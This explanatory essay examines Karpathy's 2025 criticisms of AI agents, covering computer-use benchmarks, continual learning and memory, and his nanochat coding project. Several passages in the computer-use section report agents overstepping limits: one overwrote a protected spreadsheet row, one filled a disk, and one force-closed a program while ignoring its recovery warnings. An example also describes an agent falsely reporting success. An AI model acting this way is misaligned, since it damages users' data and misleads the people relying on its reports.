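Karpathy named two of the agents' faults together: "they're not multimodal enough, they can't do computer use and all this stuff." Multimodality is the ability to take in and produce images, sound and page layouts as well as text. Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as an office worker does. He gave no example of either fault and didn't say how good an agent would have to be. A few minutes later he said that companies were now training computer-using agents on top of language models, and that agents had become "a lot more competent", which if anything softened the complaint.

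Karpathy told Patel that transformers, the networks behind today's LLMs, learn patterns from audio and video as well as text, so his complaint must have been about how well the products of 2025 did this. He came closest to giving reasons more than an hour later, when Patel asked why a supposedly general technology was earning most of its money from programming.

### Code and slides

Karpathy answered that programming has always worked through text, which LLMs handle best, and that the internet is full of code to train on. Programmers had also spent decades building tools that an agent can use. One is the diff, which shows the lines that changed between two versions of a file. If an agent corrects one line in a sign-up form, the programmer sees the old line in red and the new one in green, and can approve the change in seconds.

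Slides have neither advantage. They are little graphics arranged in space, and Karpathy said no tool shows users what an agent has changed in them, so "someone has to build it."

An agent's failure to see its mistakes and a person's difficulty checking its work are separate problems that need different fixes. Suppose an agent shrinks a chart to make room for a caption and pushes the company logo off the edge of the slide. If the model cannot tell from the image that the logo is gone, that is a perception error, which a better model would probably fix. But a manager may also have to flip through two versions of a forty-slide presentation to find out what the agent changed. A better model would not help her much with that, but ordinary software engineers could build a good comparison tool.

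Karpathy exaggerated the contrast a little. PowerPoint has a command for comparing two presentations, and a modern PowerPoint file is largely text, with the position of each box stored as numbers. An agent can edit those numbers without looking at the screen, and a program can list the ones that changed. But the manager can't judge whether a slide looks right from learning that a box's horizontal position went from 914400 to 1828800. When Patel described the models' failures on text-only work, Karpathy conceded that the explanation was also incomplete.

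### How an agent files an expense claim

Suppose an employee asks an agent to claim back a $38 taxi fare through the company's expenses website. The agent's program takes a screenshot and puts it in the context window with the request. The model then has to find the boxes for the amount and the date and read the receipt. A label halfway between two boxes or a receipt with several plausible numbers can mislead it. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), which tests computer use on long office tasks, includes a real Airbnb receipt that lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes. The agent must claim the total, $2,353.99.

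Next, the model outputs an action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left of the screen and 410 from the top, and the program moves the pointer there. If the position is slightly off, the click may land in the neighbouring box, and the fare may be entered as the number of passengers. ScreenSpot-Pro tests how well models locate the right spot. TechRadar reports a score of 92.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would therefore miss about one target in fourteen. It gives scores of 87.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

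After each action the program takes another screenshot and the cycle repeats. The screen can change between a screenshot and the action that follows. A box warning that the session is about to expire might cover the form, so that the next few keystrokes don't reach it. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, an agent booking a Paris hotel has to close an advertisement that drifts around the page. The agent locates the Close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement in one of the benchmark's own runs, so *OSWORLD 2.0* goes too far when it argues that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for this delay. GPT-5.5 got around a similar problem in Chrome's dinosaur game by writing a script that scanned the picture and pressed the keys.

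The agent then clicks "Submit". If the site rejects the claim because a category is missing, the only sign may be a line of small red text. If the agent stops there and reports success, the employee isn't reimbursed. Opening the list of submitted claims would reveal the mistake. The agents that XLANG Lab studied did little of this work, spending less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them.

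XLANG Lab also traced a much longer expense claim, for a trip to a conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent took 493 steps across five applications. It looked up account codes in the travel policy, found the employee's number in an old report, and checked the receipts against bank records. It then wrote a short program to assemble three attachments and submitted the claim. It scored 0.76 out of 1 because it had entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The agent had navigated every application and filled in the whole form, but a strict finance department would still have sent the claim back.

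### Short tasks

In October 2025 the best-known test of computer use was *OSWorld*, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere had released the year before. An agent receives an instruction and a virtual Linux computer with common free software. The agent might have to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation or fill the background of an image with green. When the agent stops, a program passes or fails it based only on whether the computer is in the required state. The research group Epoch AI reviewed all 361 commonly used tasks and found that the median task needs only six actions. The college students who provided the human baseline typically took two minutes per task and succeeded 72 per cent of the time.

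Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few weeks before Karpathy's interview, scored 62.9 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark, according to gentic.news. Karpathy's claim that "they can't do computer use" was therefore already false if taken literally, but it was fair as a judgement on a possible hire, since few employers would keep an intern who failed more than a third of their two-minute tasks.

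Agents passed the human score less than five months after the interview. Future Humanism (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75 per cent in March 2026, compared with 72.4 per cent for people. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85 per cent, according to R&D World (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists a specialised system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2 per cent.

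The comparison with people favours the agents. The students took the original test, before its developers corrected many of the tasks, and some probably had to learn unfamiliar programs during it. Epoch AI also found that an agent could do about 15 per cent of the tasks by typing commands alone, and another 30 per cent largely by writing scripts. A rising score could therefore come partly from better programming, and nobody disputed that agents were improving at that. About a tenth of the tasks had serious errors, so scores around 90 per cent may be close to the highest achievable.

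Some of the difficulty came from unclear instructions, which a person at work would ask a colleague to clarify. One instruction asked the agent to "align" text boxes on three slides. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought this could mean moving either the boxes or the words inside them, while the other thought it more clearly meant the words.

### Longer office work

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because the original benchmark left the best agents little room to improve. The new version's 108 tasks include visa applications, purchase orders and video edits, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. New emails and chat messages can arrive while the agent is working, and in some tasks it has to ask a simulated user for missing information. Two people worked through every task to confirm that it was possible, but there is no measured human score like the 72 per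 cent on the original.

Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints. Partial credit measures how many the agent satisfied, and a task counts as complete only if the agent satisfied them all. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, completed only 20.6 per cent of the new tasks, with 54.8 per cent partial credit. In XLANG Lab's breakdown by length, no model completed any task that takes people longer than about two and three-quarter hours. Opus 4.8 cost roughly 72 dollars an attempt, or about 350 dollars for each task it completed.

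Scores rose quickly over the following months, but the test was also changing. The table combines XLANG Lab's first results with Anthropic's figures for the August version, as reported by Vellum, and for OSWorld 2.1. The OSWorld 2.1 figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which reports only partial-credit scores.

| Version of the test | Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Source |
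|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| 2.0, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Vellum |
| 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.5% | Anthropic |
| 2.1, offline set | GPT-6 Astra | – | 79.5% | Anthropic |
| 2.1, offline set | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 81.5% | Anthropic |
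| 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% | Anthropic |

Fable 5.1 scored almost six points higher on the newer version of the test than on the older one. About half of the apparent rise from 77.9 to 89.3 per cent therefore seems to come from the change in the test, and half from the better model. Small differences in the completion rate mean little, because one task is worth nearly a whole point. In results listed by Steel.dev, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed slightly more tasks on a medium reasoning setting than on the maximum.

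Agents have also become faster. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times are well below the human median, and an agent can work overnight. But partial credit is a poor guide to whether anyone can leave an agent unsupervised. On a task with 27 equal checkpoints, a score of 89 per cent means that someone still has to find about three that are wrong.

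Other tests of office work give lower figures. AutomationBench simulates office tasks that span several applications (Fame Systems, 2026). Fable 5 scored 17.1 per cent on it and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4, and Anthropic now reports 51.4 for Fable 5.2 and 53.9 for Gemini 4 Carbon. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8. Progress has been very rapid, but even the top scores leave about half of the simulated office work and more than half of the freelance work undone.

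Greg Brockman, whose slogan Karpathy had objected to, was more impressed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, he suggested that computer use could mark the start of the "AGI era" (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tried on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office met the group's standard for an employee.

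### What still goes wrong

XLANG Lab found that agents in mid-2026 were mostly competent at clicking and coding. They failed because they dropped instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. In one task, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders while the manager keeps revising the rules by chat. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late message approving one purchase. The message was legible, so better vision would not have prevented the mistake.

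Perception still causes some failures. Only 11 per cent of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were also easy for the agents, and XLANG Lab attributes this largely to moving screens and to work that someone has to check by eye. On Chartography, a test of reading charts without tools, Fable 5.1 scored 44.8 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 73.4 per cent, which still makes the newer model a risky choice for preparing a board presentation.

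Agents also avoid the screen when they can. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on OSWorld 2.0 working through code, files and direct connections to software, which turned office work back into the kind of text that Karpathy said LLMs handle best. This is often quicker than clicking, and an employer may not care how the work gets done. But in the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Another task required it to follow a video tutorial and build an animated slide from movable objects. It identified the right techniques but produced a series of pictures instead. The animation might look right when played, but a colleague who wanted to move one shape would have to rebuild the slide.

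Karpathy's example has therefore held up better than his blunt statement about computer use. OpenAI says customers are using GPT-6 Astra to make "more on-brand decks", but the company is praising its own product, and we can't tell from this how long those customers spend checking the slides. Meanwhile, coding agents have begun to check how their own work looks. Willison gave Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and left it to work. When he came back, he saw it open a window in his normal browser and go to the faulty dialogue box, though he hadn't told it to use a browser.

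That kind of initiative is useful when the owner is nearby but riskier when nobody is watching. XLANG Lab describes an agent that had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Another kept force-closing an office program and ignoring its warnings about recovering documents. An agent could damage something else while doing a task and still get full marks on a test that checks only the finished file.

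Mowshowitz argued in October 2025 that agents outside programming were held back less by a lack of intelligence than by missing context and trouble with particular tasks, "especially around computer use details". He thought much of this could be solved quickly if people put in the work. He was proved right on short tasks within months, and ten years now looks far too long an estimate for basic computer use. Missing context has proved harder to fix. The agent handling the purchase orders could open the chat, read the messages and edit the spreadsheet, but it still lost track of what the manager had approved.

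## Continual learning and memory

"You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," Karpathy told Patel while listing the agents' faults. He called the missing ability continual learning, a term that covers two problems. An agent forgets what its user told it yesterday, and it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. Saved notes would fix the forgetting, but they wouldn't be enough to make the agent good at its job.

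Suppose a podcast producer hires an assistant. On the first day she tells him to leave guests' swearing in, and he writes it down. Over the next six months he learns which digressions listeners enjoy and how long a silence can last before it becomes awkward. The producer could not have put either into instructions. An agent with good notes could follow the instruction about swearing as well as he does and still be no better at judging silences in its sixth month than in its first.

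### What the weights and the context window retain

Karpathy's explanation starts from his comparison of the weights to a hazy recollection and the context window to working memory. Patel had estimated that the context window stores about 35 million times as much per token as the weights, 320 kilobytes compared with 0.07 bits. A bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the weights have room for roughly one such answer per 13 tokens of training text.

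The figure for the context window is the size of the KV cache. As the network processes a token, each of its layers calculates lists of numbers called keys and values. When the network processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to draw on their content. The program stores both in the cache so the network doesn't have to recalculate them. The Llama 3 model in Patel's example has 80 layers, and each one calculates eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each. That makes 163,840 numbers per token, or 320 kilobytes at two bytes a number.

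The comparison helps explain why a model can quote a document in its context window but often only paraphrase one from its training. Each token in the window has its own record that the network can read directly, whereas all the training text shares the same weights. But 35 million greatly overstates the difference in information. The network calculates the cache from the text and the weights, so the cache can't hold more information about the text than the text does. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. If every bit in the weights were useful, the gap would be about 230-fold at most.

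Mowshowitz doubted that the compression was so dramatic, since most training tokens contain little that is new. The amount of compression also varies widely around the average. If a model can memorise a random string almost at once, as Karpathy said, its weights could also hold one user's instruction exactly. The hard part is deciding what to train on, and training without damaging what the model already knows.

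### Karpathy's proposal for a sleep phase

Karpathy told Patel that while he is awake, he builds up a context window of the day's events. During sleep the window disappears, and some process distils part of it into the weights of his brain. He said language models had no equivalent. He wanted a phase in which a model reviews what happened, thinks about it at length, generates practice material from it and trains on the result. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that anyone knows how sleep does this in people. He may be right, but an engineer could build Karpathy's version without knowing that.

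In the podcast example, the producer might spend an afternoon correcting the agent's cuts. Overnight, a program would give the model the whole session. The model might infer that she keeps a silence when the guest is about to admit something and trims it when the guest is just searching for a word. It would then generate a few hundred passages with both kinds of silence, edit them the same way, and train on them. The next morning, the context window would be empty, but the agent would handle silences more like she does.

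Training on the afternoon's transcript alone would mostly teach the model to reproduce the transcript. Karpathy made a similar point about books, which he treats as "a set of prompts for me to do synthetic data generation". Readers learn by doing something with what they read, such as arguing about it at a book club, while a model in pre-training only predicts the next token. He also warned that the practice material a model generates for itself has too little variety, so training on a lot of it makes the model worse.

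He suggested that each person might have a separate set of weights, perhaps a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjusts a large model by training a small number of added weights. One table of weights in a big network might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. Engineers freeze that table, train two narrow ones, say 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, and add their product to the original. The two narrow tables together have about 262,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as the full one. A company could therefore run one large model for everybody and load each customer's small tables with it.

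Karpathy thought longer context windows were part of the answer. He mentioned the sparse attention in DeepSeek v3.2, a Chinese model, as a way to make very long windows practical. With sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. But he didn't think longer windows would be enough, because people evidently move some of what they learn into long-term storage.

Later in the interview he described a way for models to learn from one another. People pass written records down the generations, and he thought the lack of anything similar was holding LLMs back. In the simplest case, a model would edit a giant scratchpad for itself as it read and worked. "Why can't an LLM write a book for the other LLMs?" he asked. He answered that the models were still too childlike to create a culture, however much they had memorised.

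### Patel's case that learning on the job limits AI's value

Patel had been raising this subject for months. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that large companies had failed to transform their work with LLMs because the models don't improve as employees do, not because management was stuffy. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten on jobs that should have suited them. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but he had no way to give a model general feedback that it would retain.

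He compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words, and weaker for an agent that matches invoices, since most of what a new employee needs to know for that job would fit on a few pages.

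Patel found that models did learn within a session. After he rewrote the first few paragraphs of a model's essay and explained why, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve this problem. Claude Code summarizes a long session and continues from the summary, and Patel found that it often undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

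Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had said on Patel's podcast that even then, companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years by collecting data on each one. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected the models to become much more valuable at that point, since every copy could share what the others had learned.

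Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had a similar date in mind but disagreed with Patel about the main obstacle. In a reply to the essay, he wrote that on most useful tasks something other than the inability to learn on the job held the models back. In software engineering, he said, they couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at working as agents. The following year and a half largely supports him. Agents improved enormously at programming and computer use while their weights stayed fixed between releases, so a lack of continual learning can't have been the main obstacle there. Greenblatt accepted that it might be the obstacle for Patel's podcast work, though he suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would fix that too.

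### Whether it might emerge from training or longer context

In the interview, Patel suggested, more optimistically, that models might come to learn over longer periods if engineers rewarded them for their performance across many sessions. Learning within the context window had emerged in the same way during pre-training, without anyone designing it. A model that happened to write itself a useful note in its first session would do better in its fifth, and RL would strengthen the habit of writing notes.

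Karpathy was unconvinced, because models with an empty context window are "always restarting from scratch". That is a good objection to the idea that the weights will start updating themselves, but Patel had also mentioned writing to an external memory, which persists between sessions. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) supports a modest version of his suggestion, concluding that RL on tasks with checkable answers can refine how agents use retained experience. In that case, engineers supply the memory and training improves how agents use it, which falls short of continual learning emerging on its own.

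Mowshowitz thought both men overstated the importance of continual learning. He cited an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that in theory one can put everything in the context window, and said people had put remarkably little effort into better memory tools. He thought the important difference between people and models was sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves from each example. The assistant editor might learn about silences from three corrections, while a model in training might need thousands.

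Keeping everything in the context window takes a lot of hardware memory, at least with a model like Patel's. At 320 kilobytes a token, the cache would outgrow the model's own weights after about 430,000 tokens. An agent that processed 100,000 tokens a day would reach that point in its first week and need about 8 terabytes after 250 working days. Newer designs store much less per token, so this problem may well shrink. Sample efficiency is harder to solve, because a longer window preserves the three corrections perfectly but the model still has to draw the right lesson from them.

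### Agents that keep notes

AI companies have mostly handled memory by having agents write what they learn to a file instead of training it into the model's weights. At the start of the next session, the surrounding program puts the relevant parts of the file back into the context window. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes such a system for businesses that run agents on its service. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. An advantage over training is that if an agent records something false about a customer, someone can find the sentence and delete it, which nobody can do with a set of weights.

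Netflix uses the system to carry corrections from one session to the next, including those a person makes during a conversation. This is almost exactly what Karpathy said agents couldn't do. Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, reports that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97 per cent. Without the original error rate, we can't tell how good the agents became, but a drop is unsurprising because an agent without memory will keep making the same avoidable mistake.

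In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called dreaming (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a scheduled process reviews past sessions and existing notes for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, then reorganises the memory. It can combine what several agents have learned, and developers can choose to approve the changes first. In its own tests, the legal AI company Harvey found that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming, partly because they remembered workarounds for awkward file types. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100 per cent, the original rate must have been about 17 per cent or lower.

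Dreaming reviews the day, as in the first half of Karpathy's sleep phase, but it changes only the notes. It is also close to his idea of a scratchpad for other models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) took that idea further, with agents that learned from ordinary feedback while their weights stayed fixed. The lessons they stored also helped other models, whichever model had written them. A company that changes models therefore need not lose what its agents have learned, and a manual written by one LLM for others, which would be a simple version of the book Karpathy described, no longer seems far off.

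### Tests of learning from experience

Customers' figures can't show how much of an agent's performance comes from learning. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Continual Learning Bench* by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They then divided the improvement by the largest possible improvement. If an agent scored 40 out of 100 when starting fresh and 55 with experience, it gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent.

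In one of the benchmark's six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for everything else. The agent isn't told any of this, so it has to work it out and use what it learns to answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change some formats, which makes part of what the agent has learned wrong. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent improves with practice, and remembering instructions would be little help.

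Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window performed best, gaining 25.4 per cent. Claude Code, running the same model, gained 23.9 per cent, too small a difference to rank the two. With GPT-5.4, leaving the whole history in context gained 20.1 per cent, and Mem0, a tool that extracts and retrieves memories, gained 20.2. Two other memory tools gained only 8.6 and 7.8 per cent with that model. Asawa and colleagues concluded that leaving the history in context beats dedicated memory systems, which is true of most of them but not of Mem0.

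These results support Mowshowitz's view of long context, but the test favoured that approach because each task had only tens of problems. An agent's full history grows far longer over months of work. The results also show that the models of spring 2026 learned little from experience. The agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback had shown they were wrong. In a task based on medical studies, even the top system learned almost nothing and seemed to be misled by chance correlations. A bigger memory would not have helped, because the system already had the relevant evidence.

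*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on work closer to an office job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments. Each series is set in a single role, and an agent has to pass one assignment to receive the next. In one series, a chip team is keeping an old processor design and wants to know which newer bug fixes it needs. The agent first lists the fixes that matter. Two assignments later, it has to adapt one of them to the old design, using its earlier discovery that the design lacks a signal the fix depends on.

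Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 passed 42.2 per cent of the assignments on the first attempt, and 47.7 per cent when it could revise a failed attempt after feedback. Even with revisions, it finished only 28 of the 120 series. The marking is strict. An agent must satisfy all of about 27 criteria, and a single failure forfeits the rest of the series. A low score may therefore result from weak work as easily as from weak learning. The exam's developers say that telling the two apart would require repeating the exam with the agent's memory wiped before each series, but they have not reported such a run.

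Their comparison of the software around the models is more informative. With the same six models, the program Hermes-Agent averaged 28.2 per cent with revisions and OpenClaw averaged 16.8. The programs differ in more than memory, but a gap that size supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that better tools could achieve a lot with existing models.

### Training the weights during use

Neither test included a method that changes the weights, which was the part Karpathy considered missing. The main danger of changing them is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skill at old tasks when it learns new ones (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025). The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps an agent edit podcasts may make it worse at arithmetic. Behrouz and Mirrokni's *Introducing Nested Learning*, which Google published three weeks after the interview, proposes having different parts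 of a network learn at different speeds.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) built on this with a method very similar to Karpathy's proposal. An early version had been public since September 2025, a month before he told Patel that models had no sleep-like phase. While awake, the model takes in new material. During sleep, it switches on some unused weights in a slow-changing part of the network and trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one knew. The new knowledge gets its own space, so it does less damage to the old. The model then "dreams" by generating practice material about what it has just learned and training on it, with RL to favour the material that helps.

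One experiment measured how well a model answered questions about a passage it could no longer consult. Before any training, it got 31.9 per cent right. Training on the passage raised this to only 33.4 per cent, much as Karpathy's remarks about reading would suggest. The full sleep method reached 48.9 per cent, but without dreaming the score fell to 35.7, so most of the benefit came from the practice material. SEAL, an earlier method that also has a model write its own training data, had already reached 46.7 per cent. When the model had to absorb 200 passages in one run, the sleep method scored 46.2 per cent. It used only five dreams per passage, so the result doesn't show whether months of nightly practice would cause the loss of variety that worried Karpathy.

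The researchers also tested forgetting directly by teaching models to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pre-training. A model that relied on its context window could translate either language when it learned only that one, but lost most of this ability when it learned one after the other. Ordinary fine-tuning erased the ability to translate at least one of them. With three rounds of consolidation, the sleep method worked almost as well when a model learned both languages as when it learned only one.

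This is the best answer so far to the complaint that models can't turn experience into lasting knowledge, but it is an early one. A model that answers fewer than half the questions correctly about something it has just studied would not satisfy an employer, and a notes file would work better for a simple fact. The experiments used small models, with about eight billion weights or fewer, and covered facts, languages and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to check whether a model has learned a podcast producer's taste in silences. In October 2026, a year after Karpathy made the same complaint, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed LLMs as "largely static".

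## Cognitive robustness and the failures on his own code

In an April 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia, Karpathy called it "insane" that one of Anthropic's best models could rework a 100,000-line program but would also tell him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). Walking makes sense for most trips that short, but he would need to drive there to have the car washed.

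In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents lacked intelligence. He knew they could pass very hard exams, but he said their ability wasn't robust, meaning that they could fail in a simple situation if it differed from their training data. He said they were bad at "going off the data manifold of what exists on the internet", or handling anything unlike the text they had learned from. His main evidence came from the program he had just finished writing.

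### Eight processors and a missing component

nanochat, his 8,000-line chatbot project, is mostly in the programming language Python. When Karpathy released it on 13 October 2025, he suggested renting eight graphics processors, or GPUs, for about 24 dollars an hour. After four hours they would produce a chatbot that could just about hold a conversation, according to Willison. Karpathy wanted people to learn from the code by retyping it themselves, so he kept it short and left out anything it could do without.

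Karpathy told Patel that he still wrote much of his code himself, with a model autocompleting it. He went to the right place in the file and typed a few letters, and the model usually filled in the rest correctly. He found this quicker than explaining in English what he wanted. He had tried Claude Code and Codex on the project, but called them "net unhelpful" in a post that Willison quotes.

In his best example, the eight GPUs each hold a full copy of the network and train on different text. For one weight, the first GPU might compute an increase of 0.04 and the second a decrease of 0.02. The GPUs have to combine their results into a single change, normally the average, before any of them updates its copy. Otherwise the copies diverge, and the engineer ends up with eight poorly trained networks instead of one good one.

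PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has a standard component for this called Distributed Data Parallel, or DDP. An engineer puts the network inside it, and it shares the changes between GPUs automatically. Karpathy didn't need it, because he had written his own routine to do this in the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights. But the agents kept trying to get him to use DDP, and he said they "couldn't get past that."

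The agents had some reason to suspect a mistake, because so many programs use DDP that when it is missing, somebody has probably forgotten it. Mowshowitz called this assumption a reasonable prior. He thought the real fault was that nobody could persuade the models to drop it.

Suppose that when a multi-GPU program lacks DDP, the omission is a mistake 99 times out of 100. A programmer reviewing such a program then finds a working replacement in the optimiser, which is perhaps 1,000 times as likely to be there if the author left DDP out on purpose. The odds change from 99 to 1 in favour of a mistake to about 10 to 1 against. A competent programmer would make this adjustment in a few seconds. The agents failed to make it even though they could see the replacement, so better memory between sessions would not have helped.

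### Other faults, and two jobs that went well

The agents also filled the code with try-catch statements, which tell a program how to carry on when a step fails. A payment website needs these so that one bad request doesn't bring down the whole service, but a small program for learners should often just stop at an error, because that shows where the problem is. The agents also used deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise people to stop using. They made the program longer and more complicated, and Karpathy didn't think the result was worth the time it took him to clean up.

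Patel was surprised, since the techniques in nanochat were already in published papers and possibly in public code. He asked why a model couldn't add one of them on request. "They know, but they don't fully know," Karpathy replied. The models knew something about each technique but could not fit it into a program built on his assumptions and style.

Agents did help with two parts of the project. One was the code that generates a report, which was fairly routine and did little harm if it went wrong. The other was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Karpathy wanted a faster version in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He already had tests and a Python version that he understood completely, so he could check the agent's work without being an expert in Rust.

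Karpathy had some success with questions too. If he had 20 minutes to spare, he would paste all of nanochat into GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's most powerful model, and he often found its answers surprisingly good. Willison had more success with an agent on the same project. He wanted to run a finished nanochat model on his Mac, which lacked the kind of GPU the model was designed for, so he let Claude Code experiment until it found a way. He didn't need the solution to be elegant, and he could tell it worked because the model ran.

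### Too much memory

Karpathy blamed the agents' mistakes on "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things on the Internet". He argued that facts a network picks up in pre-training can interfere with its general methods for solving problems. He thinks people benefit from being bad at memorising. A child who can't recite a page has to find the pattern in it, which is less necessary for a model that can recite the page.

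As a remedy, Karpathy proposed a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the methods of thinking but drops most of the facts. It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. He guessed that a billion weights might be enough, and that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a model that size. At two bytes per weight, it would take up 2 gigabytes, small enough for a phone, whereas a trillion-weight model takes up 2,000 gigabytes.

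Karpathy thought today's models had to be so large because their training data was so bad. He said a random page from a pre-training collection might be a jumble of stock symbols, nothing like an article in The Wall Street Journal. The network uses much of its capacity to compress such material. He proposed using intelligent models to pick out the parts that teach thinking, then training a small network on those. Engineers would probably also use distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one.

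Patel wondered why the core would need as many as a billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion, was far better than the original GPT-4, which he said had more than a trillion. If models could shrink that much in a couple of years, he saw no reason the core couldn't be smaller than a billion. Karpathy answered that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He also wanted the core to keep some basic knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up can't think in its head.

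Size alone isn't enough. nanochat's first model had about 561 million weights, more than half as many as the proposed core, but when Willison asked it about dogs, it claimed to be a veterinary doctor who had worked with more than 1,000 of them.

Mowshowitz predicted that the whole idea would turn out to be wrong. He imagined a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but much less knowledge, and thought that person would be "effectively kind of dumb". He saw the value of small models for saving money or doing simple jobs on a phone. But he thought knowledge and varied context were essential to thinking, especially original thinking, and he doubted that remembering more would harm him. He could once recall entire tournaments of the card game Magic, and he mentioned that star basketball players can describe every detail of old games.

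The DDP example supports Mowshowitz. Karpathy knows far more about DDP than most programmers do, and he still left it out. A model that had never come across DDP would not have tried to add it, but it might also have had trouble understanding what Karpathy's routine was for. The models seem to have failed more because they gave too little weight to his code than because they knew too much. Karpathy's milder claim, that models rely on their knowledge "a little too much sometimes", fits this explanation and doesn't require deleting the knowledge.

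One could test the stronger claim by training two models the same way, except with a particular set of facts removed from one model's training data, and comparing how well they handle an unusual program. Neither man cited an experiment like this. Coding agents have since improved a great deal. In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy credited reinforcement learning on work that a program can check, and companies putting more staff on the most valuable uses. He didn't mention smaller memories as a cause.

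### How much one project can show

Karpathy's evidence is his own impression of one project, using the models of autumn 2025. He is also an unusual programmer. Mowshowitz suspected that Karpathy's standard for code was extremely high and that the problems he worked on were especially hard for models. Someone who has been building neural networks for 15 years can often write a difficult passage faster than he can describe it, so an agent helps him little. Karpathy found the same tools very useful in Rust, where he was closer to a beginner.

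nanochat is an odd test case as well. Most companies want the defensive code that Karpathy kept deleting, and most would be glad if an agent used the standard component. An agent with exactly the same habits might have done well on an online shop's ordering system.

But Mowshowitz said he too had seen models make the same mistake repeatedly, or keep proposing the same change, because it matched their predictions. The project was also a fairly good example of the work that matters most for forecasts of rapid progress, many of which assume that AI will soon take over AI research. Patel pointed out that agents seemed to be worst at that work. Karpathy agreed, and said this was partly why he expected progress to take longer. He said agents were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before, which is what researchers are trying to do when they build new models.

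### December 2025

His opinion of the agents changed within weeks. In a January 2026 post, reported in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he roughly estimated that he had written 80 per cent of his code by hand and left 20 per cent to agents in November 2025, and that the proportions had reversed by December. He called this the biggest change to the way he worked in roughly two decades of programming, and admitted that telling a model in words what to write "hurts the ego a bit".

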